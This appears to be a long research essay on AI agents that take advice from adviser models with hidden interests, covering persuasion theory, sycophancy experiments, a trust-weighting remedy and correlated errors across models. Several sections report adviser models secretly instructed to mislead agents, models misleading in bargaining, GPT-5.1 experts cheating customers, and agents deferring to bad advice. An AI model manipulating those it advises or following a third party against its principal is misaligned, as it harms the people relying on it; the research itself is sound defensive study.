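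The example assumes that advisers' biases point in opposite directions and that the agent knows how common each one is. If every adviser wanted bigger servers and the agent still believed in an even split, it would rent about 0.09 too much on average. Shopping tools mostly gain by selling more, so an agent shouldn't count on opposite biases to cancel out. Li and Madarasz's decision maker also expects some bias and lacks only the details, so they don't show that an agent is better off unaware that conflicts exist.

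Disclosure can also do harm when advisers can prove what they say. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) considers an expert who can withhold evidence and sometimes has none, so silence could mean either. Suppose a server adviser has proof of x half of the time. If the agent knows that the adviser always wants a bigger server, it should suspect that silence conceals a low figure and rent 0.41. If the adviser is equally likely to favour small servers, the agent has no more reason to suspect a low figure than a high one and should rent 0.5.

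When the adviser really has no evidence, 0.5 is the right choice, and disclosure has moved the agent away from it. In this example the agent still gains from disclosure overall, because its suspicion is correct whenever the adviser is hiding a low figure. The paper finds that the harm can outweigh the benefit when the bias is small.

### True evidence that the adviser selected

Cheap-talk models assume that lying carries no penalty, while the unravelling argument assumed that sellers could stay silent but not lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these assumptions as the two ends of a continuum. Even an adviser that reports only true results can steer the agent by choosing what to measure.

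*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge convicts if that probability reaches 0.5, and the prosecutor chooses the kind of investigation.

An adviser that chooses which benchmark to run on a product is in the prosecutor's position. Suppose the product is good with probability 0.3. It costs 1 and is worth 2 to the principal if it is good and nothing if it is bad, so the agent needs to be at least 50% sure before it buys. Without a test, it doesn't buy. The adviser wants a benchmark that passes every good product and as many bad ones as the agent will tolerate. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, give a formula for the largest share of bad products that an adviser can recommend before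 a buyer who knows the policy stops following it:

p/(1 − p) × (v/c − 1)

Here, p is the probability that the product is good, v is the value of a good one and c is the price. The formula gives 0.3/0.7 × (2 − 1), or 3/7.

| Benchmark | Chance that the agent buys | Agent's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 |
| Passes only good products | 30% | 0.30 |
| Passes all good products and 3/7 of bad ones | 60% | 0 |

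In the last row, the product passes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7, or 0.6. Half of the passes come from good products, which is just enough for the agent to buy (assuming it buys when indifferent). The adviser makes twice as many sales as it would with a perfect test, and the agent gains nothing on average from the information, even though nobody has lied and the agent has made no mistake. If the benchmark passed any more bad products, the agent would stop buying.

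This finding depends on strict assumptions. Both sides must start from the same 30%. The adviser must publicly commit to its method before the result is known, as Cheng and You (2025) explain in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, and it must be unable to hide a result it dislikes. An agent reading a benchmark on a vendor's page usually has no such guarantee.

An adviser without such a commitment can run several tests and report only the best result. Suppose a good product passes a test 90% of the time and a bad one 20%. A pass on a single test raises the agent's belief that the product is good from 30% to 66%. If the adviser instead runs five independent tests and reports only a pass, a bad product has a 67% chance of passing at least one. The reported pass then raises the agent's belief only to 39%, so the agent shouldn't buy. The vendor's page looks the same in both cases,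 so the agent needs to know how many tests the adviser ran.

The agent may be able to avoid the problem by choosing the test itself. According to *Information Bargaining* (2025), the adviser's advantage comes partly from making the first proposal, not only from what it knows. If the agent announces that it will buy only if the product passes a test that almost all bad products fail, the adviser has to choose between selling 30% of the time and not selling at all. This works only if the adviser believes the announcement and someone can run such a test.

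### Whether an adviser model has stable goals

All these results assume that the adviser pursues a fixed goal. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models choices between tasks and had them carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models had more consistent preferences, with fewer cycles in which a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Many of the preferences had no obvious source in training, which makes it hard to guess a model's biases from what its developer rewarded.

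A consistent preference doesn't necessarily influence a model's other work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries. The rankings inferred from these choices predicted 94.4% of further choices. The researchers then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their text won a competition. Texts written for an outcome the model preferred beat those written for one it ranked low only 51.2% of the time, about the same as chance. A direct instruction to try hard produced the better text 76.8% of the time.

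Instructions therefore seem a more likely source of a steady commercial goal than a model's own preferences. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) finds that newer models give much more stable answers to decision problems, but that in some problems most of the remaining instability came from adding a sentence that stated a goal. In the server example, b is best understood as the bias of the whole service, including the operator's instructions, which can change at any time.

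The theory also requires the agent to know which biases are possible and how common each one is, and the census of MCP servers doesn't include that information. An agent can still use results that depend only on the direction of the bias, such as the one about bad news.

### Language models as advisers

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight models play the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each model saw the true number, its own bias and the payoff rule, and then sent a message. The table compares how much of the information about the true number got through, where 100% is full revelation. The models' figures exclude Llama-3.3-70B because it broke the required format too often.

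| Bias (b) | Most messages possible in theory | Information conveyed in theory | Information the models conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 53% | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 33% | 91% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 22% | 85% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 18% | 82% |

The models usually reported the true number plus their bias. When the bias (b) was 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Prompts that stressed honesty or profit made almost no difference. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that people in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts.

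This result is less reassuring for an agent that has only one recommendation and doesn't know b. Adding b is the adviser's ideal strategy when the listener takes every figure literally, because the listener then does exactly what the adviser wants, but it fails if the listener subtracts b. The study measured information with a statistical procedure that could learn the offset from many messages. An agent with a single message couldn't learn it and would choose too high a figure.

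Lack of ability also doesn't fully explain the models' openness. When the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four almost never did. Following the hint usually made the adviser worse off against this listener, so we can't tell from the study what the models would do if vagueness helped the adviser.

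Models are less open when they bargain. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models haggled over groceries, each playing both buyer and seller. In some games, only one side knew the other's price limit. A GPT-5.2 judge rated the better-informed side's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against its own interest). The averages were between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true.

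The misleading messages were not profitable. When only the seller knew both limits, the buyer still got 58% to 70% of the gains from trade. The uninformed side tended to open with an aggressive offer, while the informed side opened more softly and conceded more. Holding to its own estimate may therefore protect an agent, even though the uninformed models were somewhat too ready to believe what they were told.

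Training can make advisers better at exploiting a listener. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its bargaining profit, and it got better deals but became less honest. Cheng and You trained a 3-billion-parameter model to change another model's stance on disputed claims, and it became about as persuasive as much larger models. The skill carried over to listeners it had not trained against. An operator could use sales records to train a shopping adviser in a similar way, without telling it to mislead.

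*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) found a more benign effect of communication. Small open models that could send each other a non-binding sentence before each move switched moves 18.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% without messages, and earned more. But those messages were about the sender's next move, whereas an adviser with a hidden interest knows something about the product that the agent doesn't.

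### Language models as listeners

The theory assumes that the listener reasons as well as the adviser does. *Information Bargaining* screened five models on 62 persuasion settings with known theoretical solutions, and only OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the theory closely enough to pass. Those models date from 2025, and passing a screening test doesn't mean that a model would apply the same reasoning while shopping.

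Galat and Rizoiu tested buyers, a mix of agents and people, in a competition against simple seller programs. Some sellers recommended only good products, while others recommended everything. In markets where it made sense to buy without knowing a product's quality, recommending everything raised sales from 61% to 81% of the maximum, about half the increase expected from fully rational buyers. In markets where it did not, buyers who knew a seller recommended everything should have stopped buying, but sales fell by only 7 percentage points. Buyers had to work out the seller's policy from their results over 20 rounds, so part of this gap reflects missing information rather than poor reasoning.

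In another experiment, the customers had enough information to work out the incentive of the expert advising them. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used GPT-5.1 for both the experts and the customers. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both small and big problems. In one version, experts had to charge for the treatment they actually provided. An expert that charged 3 and 7 would earn 1 either way and have no reason to mislead. One that charged 3 and 9 would earn three times as much from the expensive treatment, so it would have a reason to give it to everyone.

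The customers looked mainly at how low the prices were, not at what the difference between them implied. By default, the experts tried to cheat when they could, and the customers' choices did little to discourage them. Both sides ran on the same model, so customers built on another model might do better. The customers also had information about the experts' costs, which an agent using a shopping tool usually would not have, so real incentives may be harder to infer.

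Praise in a tool's description is an even simpler case of cheap talk. Any provider can call its weather tool "world-class", so the phrase should not affect an agent's choice. Yet when Wang added several such phrases to a description, both models tested chose that tool about 43 percentage points more often. A specification that the agent could have verified had an equal or smaller effect.

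## Why agents follow bad advice they are able to judge

Agents often follow bad recommendations even when they have enough information to reject them. Robinson and colleagues observed this with six models in shopping, coding and web browsing. When asked to rate the bad suggestions, the same models mostly gave them low ratings. If agents can judge advice but don't use that judgment, they could avoid some of the harm by using it, without finding out who pays the adviser.

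### Three tasks and a hidden aim

Besides the shopping and coding tasks, which each had four options, the experiment included a web navigation task in which the agent followed links from site to site to find a safe download of the video game *Elden Ring*. It failed if it installed a virus or ran out of moves. Robinson and colleagues collected the pages from real websites, and some of the viruses wiped the researchers' virtual machine.

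Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8 each acted as the agent. The adviser was always GPT-5, which had the right answer and a hidden instruction either to help or to mislead. At each step it gave reasons for its suggestion in a sentence or two.

For one purchase, a 1969 Chevrolet Camaro, the helpful adviser recommended a car with over $35,000 of documented recent work and warned that a $40,000 convertible was suspiciously cheap. The malicious adviser recommended the convertible and presented its low price as a saving.

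| Task | No advice | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation (4 tasks) | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Online commerce (10 tasks) | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| Code merging (10 tasks) | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| Average success rate | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Malicious advice lowered the average success rate by 40.6 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. With a malicious adviser, the shopping agents did slightly worse than random picks, which would have been right 25% of the time.

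Agents that were better at a task without advice were not clearly better at resisting bad advice. Across the 18 combinations of model and task, the correlation between the two scores was 0.28, which is not statistically significant. With so few combinations, the true correlation could plausibly range from about −0.2 to 0.7, so skill may still offer some protection.

The small number of tasks also makes comparisons between models unreliable. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 75% to zero in web navigation, but there were only four web navigation tasks. In code merging it fell from 70% to 60%, the smallest drop of any model in any task. The average effect of malicious advice is probably too large to be an accident of which tasks the researchers chose.

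*Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) found a smaller effect in the same direction on a larger set of tasks. It tested models on navigating 96 maps, in some conditions with advice about the route. Misleading advice lowered the success rates of two older models, Command A by 18.75 points and GPT-4.1-mini by 13.54 points, even when they could see the full map and all its rewards, which gave them all the information they needed to ignore the advice.

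### How the models rated the same suggestions

Robinson and colleagues then asked the models to rate the adviser's suggested action from −1 (completely against the task's goal) to 1 (the best possible action). The average rating was −0.47 for the malicious adviser's suggestions and 0.54 for the helpful adviser's. All six models rated the malicious suggestions lower on average, and the models' combined average was also lower for those suggestions in each of the three tasks.

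The researchers conclude that the agents could evaluate the suggestions but naively trusted the adviser instead. That may overstate the agents' ability to judge the suggestions. Claude Opus 4.8's average rating for malicious suggestions was only −0.17, so it probably mistakenly approved of a fair number of them.

Some of the gap between rating and choosing may also come from the way the task was set up. In the main experiment, the agent had to reply with only the number or letter of its choice. A request for a rating makes the model evaluate the suggestion, a step it might otherwise skip. A developer could change the setup more easily than a model's tendency to trust.

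### Why the judgment does not reach the decision

Robinson and colleagues suggest that the trust comes from training on human feedback, which rewards models for satisfying users and can make them agree too readily. But the adviser in these experiments was not the user, so a habit of pleasing users doesn't obviously explain it.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that models generally give too much weight to claims in their context, and that agreeing with users is one case of this. The researchers took questions that four recent OpenAI and Anthropic models answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. Whether the user would see the answer made little difference.

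On this account, it is hard to make a model resist bad claims without also making it ignore good ones. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted only 27% of the suggestions from a source described as trustworthy, while Sonnet 5 adopted 98%.

The position of an argument in the prompt also affects how often a model follows it. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, gave Qwen3.5-27B questions that it almost never got wrong, with a note arguing for a wrong answer. The error rate rose from 1% to 67% when the note came before the question, and to 40% when it came after the answer options. A note with no argument raised the error rate less, to about 11% in the system message before the question and 22% after the options. *Not All Flips Are Conformity*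 (2026) likewise found that wrong explanations written for a particular question persuaded models more often than generic text did, although it used questions chosen because models were easily swayed on them.

A model that can see its own earlier reasoning and answer is harder to mislead, but also harder to correct. On questions the model got right only some of the time, a false argument made it abandon 40% of its correct answers, but only about 21% when Ni first showed the model its earlier reasoning and answer. When the earlier answer was wrong and a note simply stated the right one, the model corrected 23% of its errors if it had seen its earlier answer and 80% if it had not. These results come from one model and one set of exam-style questions.

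Some models that give in to a wrong answer still keep part of the reasoning behind the correct one. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested models on statements that require an unspoken step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. Scripted agents then unanimously gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. In three of four models, Ni and Zou could still detect the original unspoken step (here, Spain) after the model had switched to the wrong answer. When they artificially strengthened that signal, two of the models tended to return to their original answer. Nobody has shown that models in the shopping experiment also kept such traces.

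### A remedy that hides the argument

Robinson and colleagues designed a procedure that keeps the adviser's argument away from the agent's judgment. It queries the model three times in separate contexts and then combines the answers.

1. One query reads the advice and extracts only the recommended action, such as "buy listing C".
2. Another rates that action from −1 to 1 without seeing the advice.
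3. A third picks an action without seeing the advice or the rating.
4. A formula uses the rating to update the agent's trust in the adviser, then compares that trust with an estimate of the agent's own skill.

Call the rating v and the current trust t, which runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. The procedure treats (1 + v)/2 as the likelihood of this advice from a helpful adviser, and the remainder, (1 − v)/2, as its likelihood from a malicious one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability P that the adviser is helpful:

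P = (1 + v)t / ((1 + v)t + (1 − v)(1 − t))

Trust moves only part of the way towards P:

new trust = t + step size × |v| × (P − t)

The factor |v| is the absolute value of the rating, so ratings near zero change trust very little. Robinson and colleagues set the step size to 0.5.

If the agent rates the first suggestion at −0.6, the likelihoods are 0.2 and 0.8, so P is 0.2. Trust then changes by 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.09, from 0.5 to 0.41.

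If the adviser and the agent favour different actions, the procedure chooses the adviser's only when its trust score is higher than the agent's skill. Robinson and colleagues estimated that skill from how often the model succeeded without advice. If the skill is 0.7 and the adviser's trust score is 0.41, the procedure chooses the agent's action.

The agent can also reject good advice. After a positive first rating v, trust becomes 0.5 + v²/4, so it exceeds the 0.7 needed to override the agent's own choice only if v is above about 0.89. A rating of 0.8 raises trust to 0.66, and the agent keeps its own choice. A second suggestion rated 0.8 would raise trust to 0.77 and win, but an agent making a single purchase never reaches a second suggestion. Even a perfect rating of 1 raises trust to just 0.75, so an agent whose skill is above 0.75 always rejects a first suggestion that contradicts its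 own choice.

This explains most of the pattern in the results. The remedy raised the average success rate by 36.4 points under malicious advice but lowered it by 17.2 points under helpful advice.

| Approach | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning in the agent's instructions | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| The remedy | 66.9% | 73.9% |
| No advice at all | 71.2% | 71.2% |

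With the remedy, the agents did about as well as they did with no advice, with either kind of adviser. They avoided most of the damage from bad advice but lost most of the benefit of good advice. On these averages, the remedy is the best option only when between about 61% and 68% of advisers are helpful. Below that range, agents would do better to ignore all advice, and above it, they would do better without the remedy. These thresholds are rough because they rest on small differences over 24 tasks. They also assume that the other advisers know the right answer and work against it, which would be unusual for a shop that merely earns commissions.

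The measured skill was arguably a poor value to use in the remedy. Robinson and colleagues also tried fixed values. At 0.5, the agent follows a first suggestion whenever its rating is above zero. In the shopping and coding tasks, that version averaged 57% under malicious advice, compared with 31% without protection, and 97% under helpful advice, compared with 95%. The ratings came from a query that had not seen the adviser's argument, so these agents apparently didn't need the adviser's reasons to recognise a good option once it was suggested.

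The same setting worked badly in web navigation, where agents given helpful advice succeeded only 33% of the time, compared with 79% on their own. The remedy, a value of 0.2, was itself dangerous. Even the worst possible rating, −1, lowers trust only from 0.5 to 0.25, which is above 0.2, so the agent still follows a first suggestion that it gives this rating. Under malicious advice, success in the shopping and coding tasks fell to zero.

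The remedy uses its rating of the advised action only to adjust trust in the adviser, so it never compares that action with the agent's own choice. A more direct design would rate both and take the action that scored higher. Robinson and colleagues did not test this design.

One test used simple instructions that warned the agent that the recommendation might be helpful or manipulative, and told it to follow the recommendation only if it believed it was correct. The warning raised success by 18.1 points under malicious advice and lowered it by 15.6 under helpful advice. It gave about half as much protection as the remedy and reduced success under helpful advice nearly as much as the remedy did, though it used fewer tokens. In code merging, it raised success under malicious advice by only 0.8 points, compared with 22.5 for the remedy.

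### Judging the advice instead of the adviser

The remedy suggests that agents can deal with hidden interests in general by judging the advice instead of the adviser. The argument has three premises: a good option benefits the principal whoever recommended it, the agent can estimate the option's value without help, and the adviser's motives no longer matter once it has done so. If all three are true, the agent can act on its own estimate without knowing who pays the adviser.

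How well a product serves the principal mostly doesn't depend on who recommended it. A laptop isn't worse because a paid adviser recommended it. But the source can matter after the choice if the adviser's operator also controls the product. Someone who recommends their own software package may be able to change it in a later update, and inspecting today's code wouldn't reveal that change.

Whether the adviser's motives still matter depends on how well the agent can judge the option itself. In the earlier example, the adviser recommends 90% of good products and 20% of bad ones, unless the seller has paid it to recommend the product. If the agent also makes its own assessment, and its mistakes are independent of the adviser's, it can multiply the two likelihood ratios. The table starts from a 50% chance that a product is good and shows the agent's belief when both the adviser and its own assessment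 favour the product.

| Agent's own assessment | Honest adviser | 30% chance the seller bought it | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 68% | 54% |
| Approves 80% of good and 30% of bad products | 92% | 85% | 76% |
| Approves 99% of good and 1% of bad products | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.1% |

An agent with almost perfect judgment can ignore the adviser's motives, but one with moderate judgment has reason to consider them, because they change its belief by up to 16 points. The argument therefore depends on its weakest premise, that the agent can judge the option's value without help.

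The claim can fail in web navigation, where the models gave the helpful adviser's suggestions an average rating of only 0.05, compared with 0.92 in code merging. Robinson and colleagues think the sites looked so dangerous that the models rated almost every step poorly. Agents could use the rating to identify many bad links, but it was little help in recognising good ones. Even with the measured skill setting, agents that used the remedy and received helpful advice succeeded 67% of the time, less often than agents with no advice.

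A related problem appeared in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. A push that looks harmless can make the puzzle impossible to finish, which may only become clear many moves later. The models were worse at recognising bad moves in Sokoban than in the other tasks, and it was the only task where the simple warning protected agents better than the remedy did.

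Many purchases have the same difficulty, because a listing doesn't show flaws such as a laptop's worn battery. Hiding the adviser's argument also leaves the seller's claims visible, so something like the made-up clinical trial in the skincare experiment could still sway a rating. A rating also can't reveal a better option that the adviser left out.

Reasoning before answering seems to help only if the model can work out the answer itself. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models that saw other models' answers. In mathematics and the physical sciences, reasoning first raised the share of correct answers the models kept when the others were wrong by 7.2 percentage points, and the share of corrections they accepted when the others were right by 9.6 points. In subjects that depend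 on recalling facts, it had no clear effect on either. An agent can often judge a code change by reasoning about it, but it can't deduce whether a stranger's laptop has been dropped. It would need outside evidence, which may take more time or money to get than the decision is worth.

### Telling correction from manipulation

An agent that rejects all advice will never be misled by a malicious adviser, so resisting bad advice is a poor measure of judgment on its own. A fair test also has to include cases where the advice is right.

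*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four small open-weight models. Each model answered a question, saw answers from six simulated peers, and answered again. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers, up from 15.6% in the baseline. When all six were right, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, a smaller rise from 32.7%.

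The evidence only partly supports the title's claim. Qu and colleagues point out that questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and that the peers gave no reasons that could have helped. The result also depends on the baseline. Qwen2.5-7B followed a unanimous group almost every time, abandoning 95.5% of its correct answers and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones. It seems easier to mislead mainly because it had already corrected 55.6% of its errors in the mixed-group baseline. The other three models did abandon correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

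General instructions to think harder made models less likely to change their answers, whether the change was a mistake or a correction. When Qu and colleagues asked the models to reconsider after seeing their peers' answers, the models abandoned fewer correct answers when the group was unanimously wrong (41.2% instead of 63.9%), but they also corrected fewer errors when the group was right (33.4% instead of 52.7%). Hussain and Nielbo found the same trade-off for every prompt they tested that demanded an immediate answer, including one they had written to avoid the trade-off. According to *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), methods that change a model's training often have this problem too.

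Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured a model's ability to tell good challenges from bad ones separately from its general readiness to give in. They used questions that a model consistently got right or consistently got wrong, and had a simulated user push for a different answer. The user was wrong in the first case and right in the second. Their measure of discrimination is:

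d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of challenges the model accepts when the user is right, and F is the share it accepts when the user is wrong. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that accepts 84% of correct challenges and 31% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1.5, and so does a model that accepts 50% and 7%. The second model accepts fewer challenges, but by this measure it is no better at telling correct ones from wrong ones.

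Of seven models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro were best at telling whether the user was right, with d′ between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong. Stronger wording mostly made little difference. But when the user cited a textbook that the model couldn't look up, five of the models gave in more readily, and four became worse at telling whether the user was right. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real ones had an advantage it would not have against a more careful deceiver.

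Basta and colleagues also told three of the models to change an answer only if re-examining the question or checkable evidence supported the change. With this instruction, Llama's rate of giving in to wrong users who claimed authority fell from 97% to 11%, but its rate of accepting correct challenges also fell, from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna gave in less often to both wrong and correct users, and was no better at telling them apart.

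The pressure in these tests came from a user, whom an assistant is supposed to serve, so an outside adviser might have less influence. Giving in on an answer also didn't predict what a model would do when it had to act. In a second study, the models worked as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only after the system confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven never made the change without confirmation, in 960 conversations each. These five included Llama and DeepSeek, which had readily abandoned correct answers. The agents had an explicit rule and a system message that the user couldn't alter. Ministral 3B, the smallest model, broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, and in 45 of those the user had claimed authority.

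## When several advisers agree

An agent that can't judge an option well by itself can ask more advisers. If three shopping tools recommend the same laptop, the agent has some reason to be more confident than if only one did, but how much more depends on why they agree.

### What makes advisers independent

Advisers are independent if their errors and interests have no common cause. Independent advisers still agree often, because when a laptop is good, for example, each has a reason to recommend it. But if the agent already knew how good the laptop was, one adviser's answer wouldn't help it predict another's.

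Advisers can agree without being independent, however many an agent asks. Ten tools built on one model may all make the same mistake. Sources that look different can also have the same author, as when one seller writes a review, a news article and a forum thread that all praise its laptop.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, works out when a further expert's agreement counts as evidence. Suppose adviser X has recommended an option and adviser Y then recommends it too. Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the option is good by:

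P(Y recommends | X recommended, option good) / P(Y recommends | X recommended, option bad)

If Y repeats everything X says, like the slavish followers of a guru in Goldman's example, the probability that Y agrees with X is 1 whether the option is good or bad, so the agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y repeats X only 80% of the time, as long as the rate is the same for good and bad options. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

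Y's agreement can add evidence even when Y is not independent of X. Suppose X recommends 90% of good products and 20% of bad ones. Its recommendation then multiplies the odds that a product is good by 4.5, the likelihood ratio. Y takes X's list and removes products with known faults, and so repeats 95% of X's good recommendations and 50% of the bad ones. Y's agreement multiplies the odds by a further 1.9, so the two recommendations together multiply them by about 8.6. If Y were independent of X and equally accurate, the combined figure would be about 20.

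In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that opinions can add evidence even when they aren't independent, and that Goldman's proof to the contrary rests on an illegitimate assumption. For example, a follower could add evidence by choosing well whom to follow. If thousands of careful developers install a package because one expert recommended it, their choice may be evidence that the expert is reliable, even if it adds little direct evidence about the package. Goldman's calculation omits this because it takes the expert's reliability as already known.

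Honest advisers can also lose their independence by listening to one another. Suppose several advisers test the product privately, with the same 90% and 20% rates, and then give their recommendations in turn. A failed test divides the odds by 8. If the first two advisers say "buy", they have multiplied the odds by about 20, so a third whose own test failed should still say "buy", and so should everyone after it. Economists call this an information cascade. Ten recommendations in a row would provide only as much evidence as the first two, although nobody has lied or reasoned badly.

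Language models may join a group with much less reason. In the experiment with simulated peers described earlier, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with a unanimous group nearly every time, whether the group was right or wrong, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the group was right. An agent should therefore collect each adviser's answer before the advisers can see one another's.

### When one party may control all the advisers

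Suppose three advisers each recommend 90% of good products and 20% of bad ones. If they are independent and all say "buy", their likelihood ratios multiply to 4.5³, or about 91. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that one party controls all of them and makes them recommend the product whatever its quality. For n advisers who all say "buy", the ratio becomes:

(0.9 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.1)

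The 0.9 at the start of each line is the chance that nobody controls the advisers, and the 0.1 is the chance that somebody does.

| Advisers who all say "buy" | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a 10% chance of shared control | Belief that the product is good, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 76% |
| 3 | 91 | 7.1 | 88% |
| 5 | 1,845 | 6.3 | 86% |
| 10 | 3.4 million | 4.1 | 81% |
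| 20 | 12 trillion | 2.1 | 68% |

After the third adviser recommends a product, each further recommendation lowers the agent's confidence that the product is good. Each honest adviser misses one good product in ten, so ten of them would all recommend a good product only 35% of the time, while ten controlled advisers would always agree. If the agent starts with even odds that the product is good and a 10% probability that the advisers are under shared control, ten matching recommendations raise the probability of shared control to 39%.

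A single dissenter can make the other advisers far more convincing. If nine of the ten say "buy" and one says "do not buy", the agent can rule out this crude kind of control, and the ratio rises to about 95,000. With five advisers, one dissent raises it from 6.3 to 51. But a controller who understood this would arrange a dissent, so the agent can rely on one only if it thinks nobody staged it.

Finding out who runs the advisers helps more than adding new ones. If the agent could reduce the chance of shared control from 10% to 1%, the ratio for the same three recommendations would rise from 7 to 41.

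*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same effect in other settings. In one example, a laboratory test for whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy is wrong 30% of the time. In addition, 1% of pots have a contamination that makes the test read "Britain" 90% of the time, wherever they were made. Confidence in a British origin peaks after five "Britain" results, then falls towards 50% as more follow.

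Gunn and colleagues also applied the model to police identity parades, using measured error rates for eyewitnesses. If one parade in a hundred is biased towards the suspect, and the probability of guilt starts at 50%, it can't reach 95% however many witnesses unanimously identify the suspect. Even if only one parade in ten thousand is biased, ten matching identifications are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues see some sense in an ancient Jewish rule under which the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, acquitted a defendant if all the judges found him guilty.

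Confidence declines in this way only if the failure makes the evidence worthless. If biased witnesses still picked out guilty suspects slightly more often than innocent ones, enough of them would eventually restore confidence. Adding more advisers would not restore it if one seller controlled them all completely.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes even when nobody controls them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

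Models may share errors because they descend from the same model. Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more often on wrong answers when they had the same developer, the same architecture or similar sizes. Outsiders cannot always see such links. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no published connection between the two models.

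But common ancestry can't explain most of the agreement. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer or architecture each added only about 7 or 8 percentage points to an agreement rate of around 40%. Models also learn from much of the same public text, and some wrong answers look plausible. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

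More accurate models agreed more on their errors in Kim and colleagues' data, even when they came from different companies. Part of this may be an artefact, because accurate models would also agree wherever the answer key is wrong. But models also share errors outside multiple-choice tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

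Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of independent advisers. If k advisers' errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth about:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine worth 2.2 independent models. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than 2.6 independent ones.

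When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so a few of the shared errors may be reasonable readings, but Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the gap. The results look worse for estimates of quantities. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), thirty guesses from different small models were worth 1.65 independent ones.

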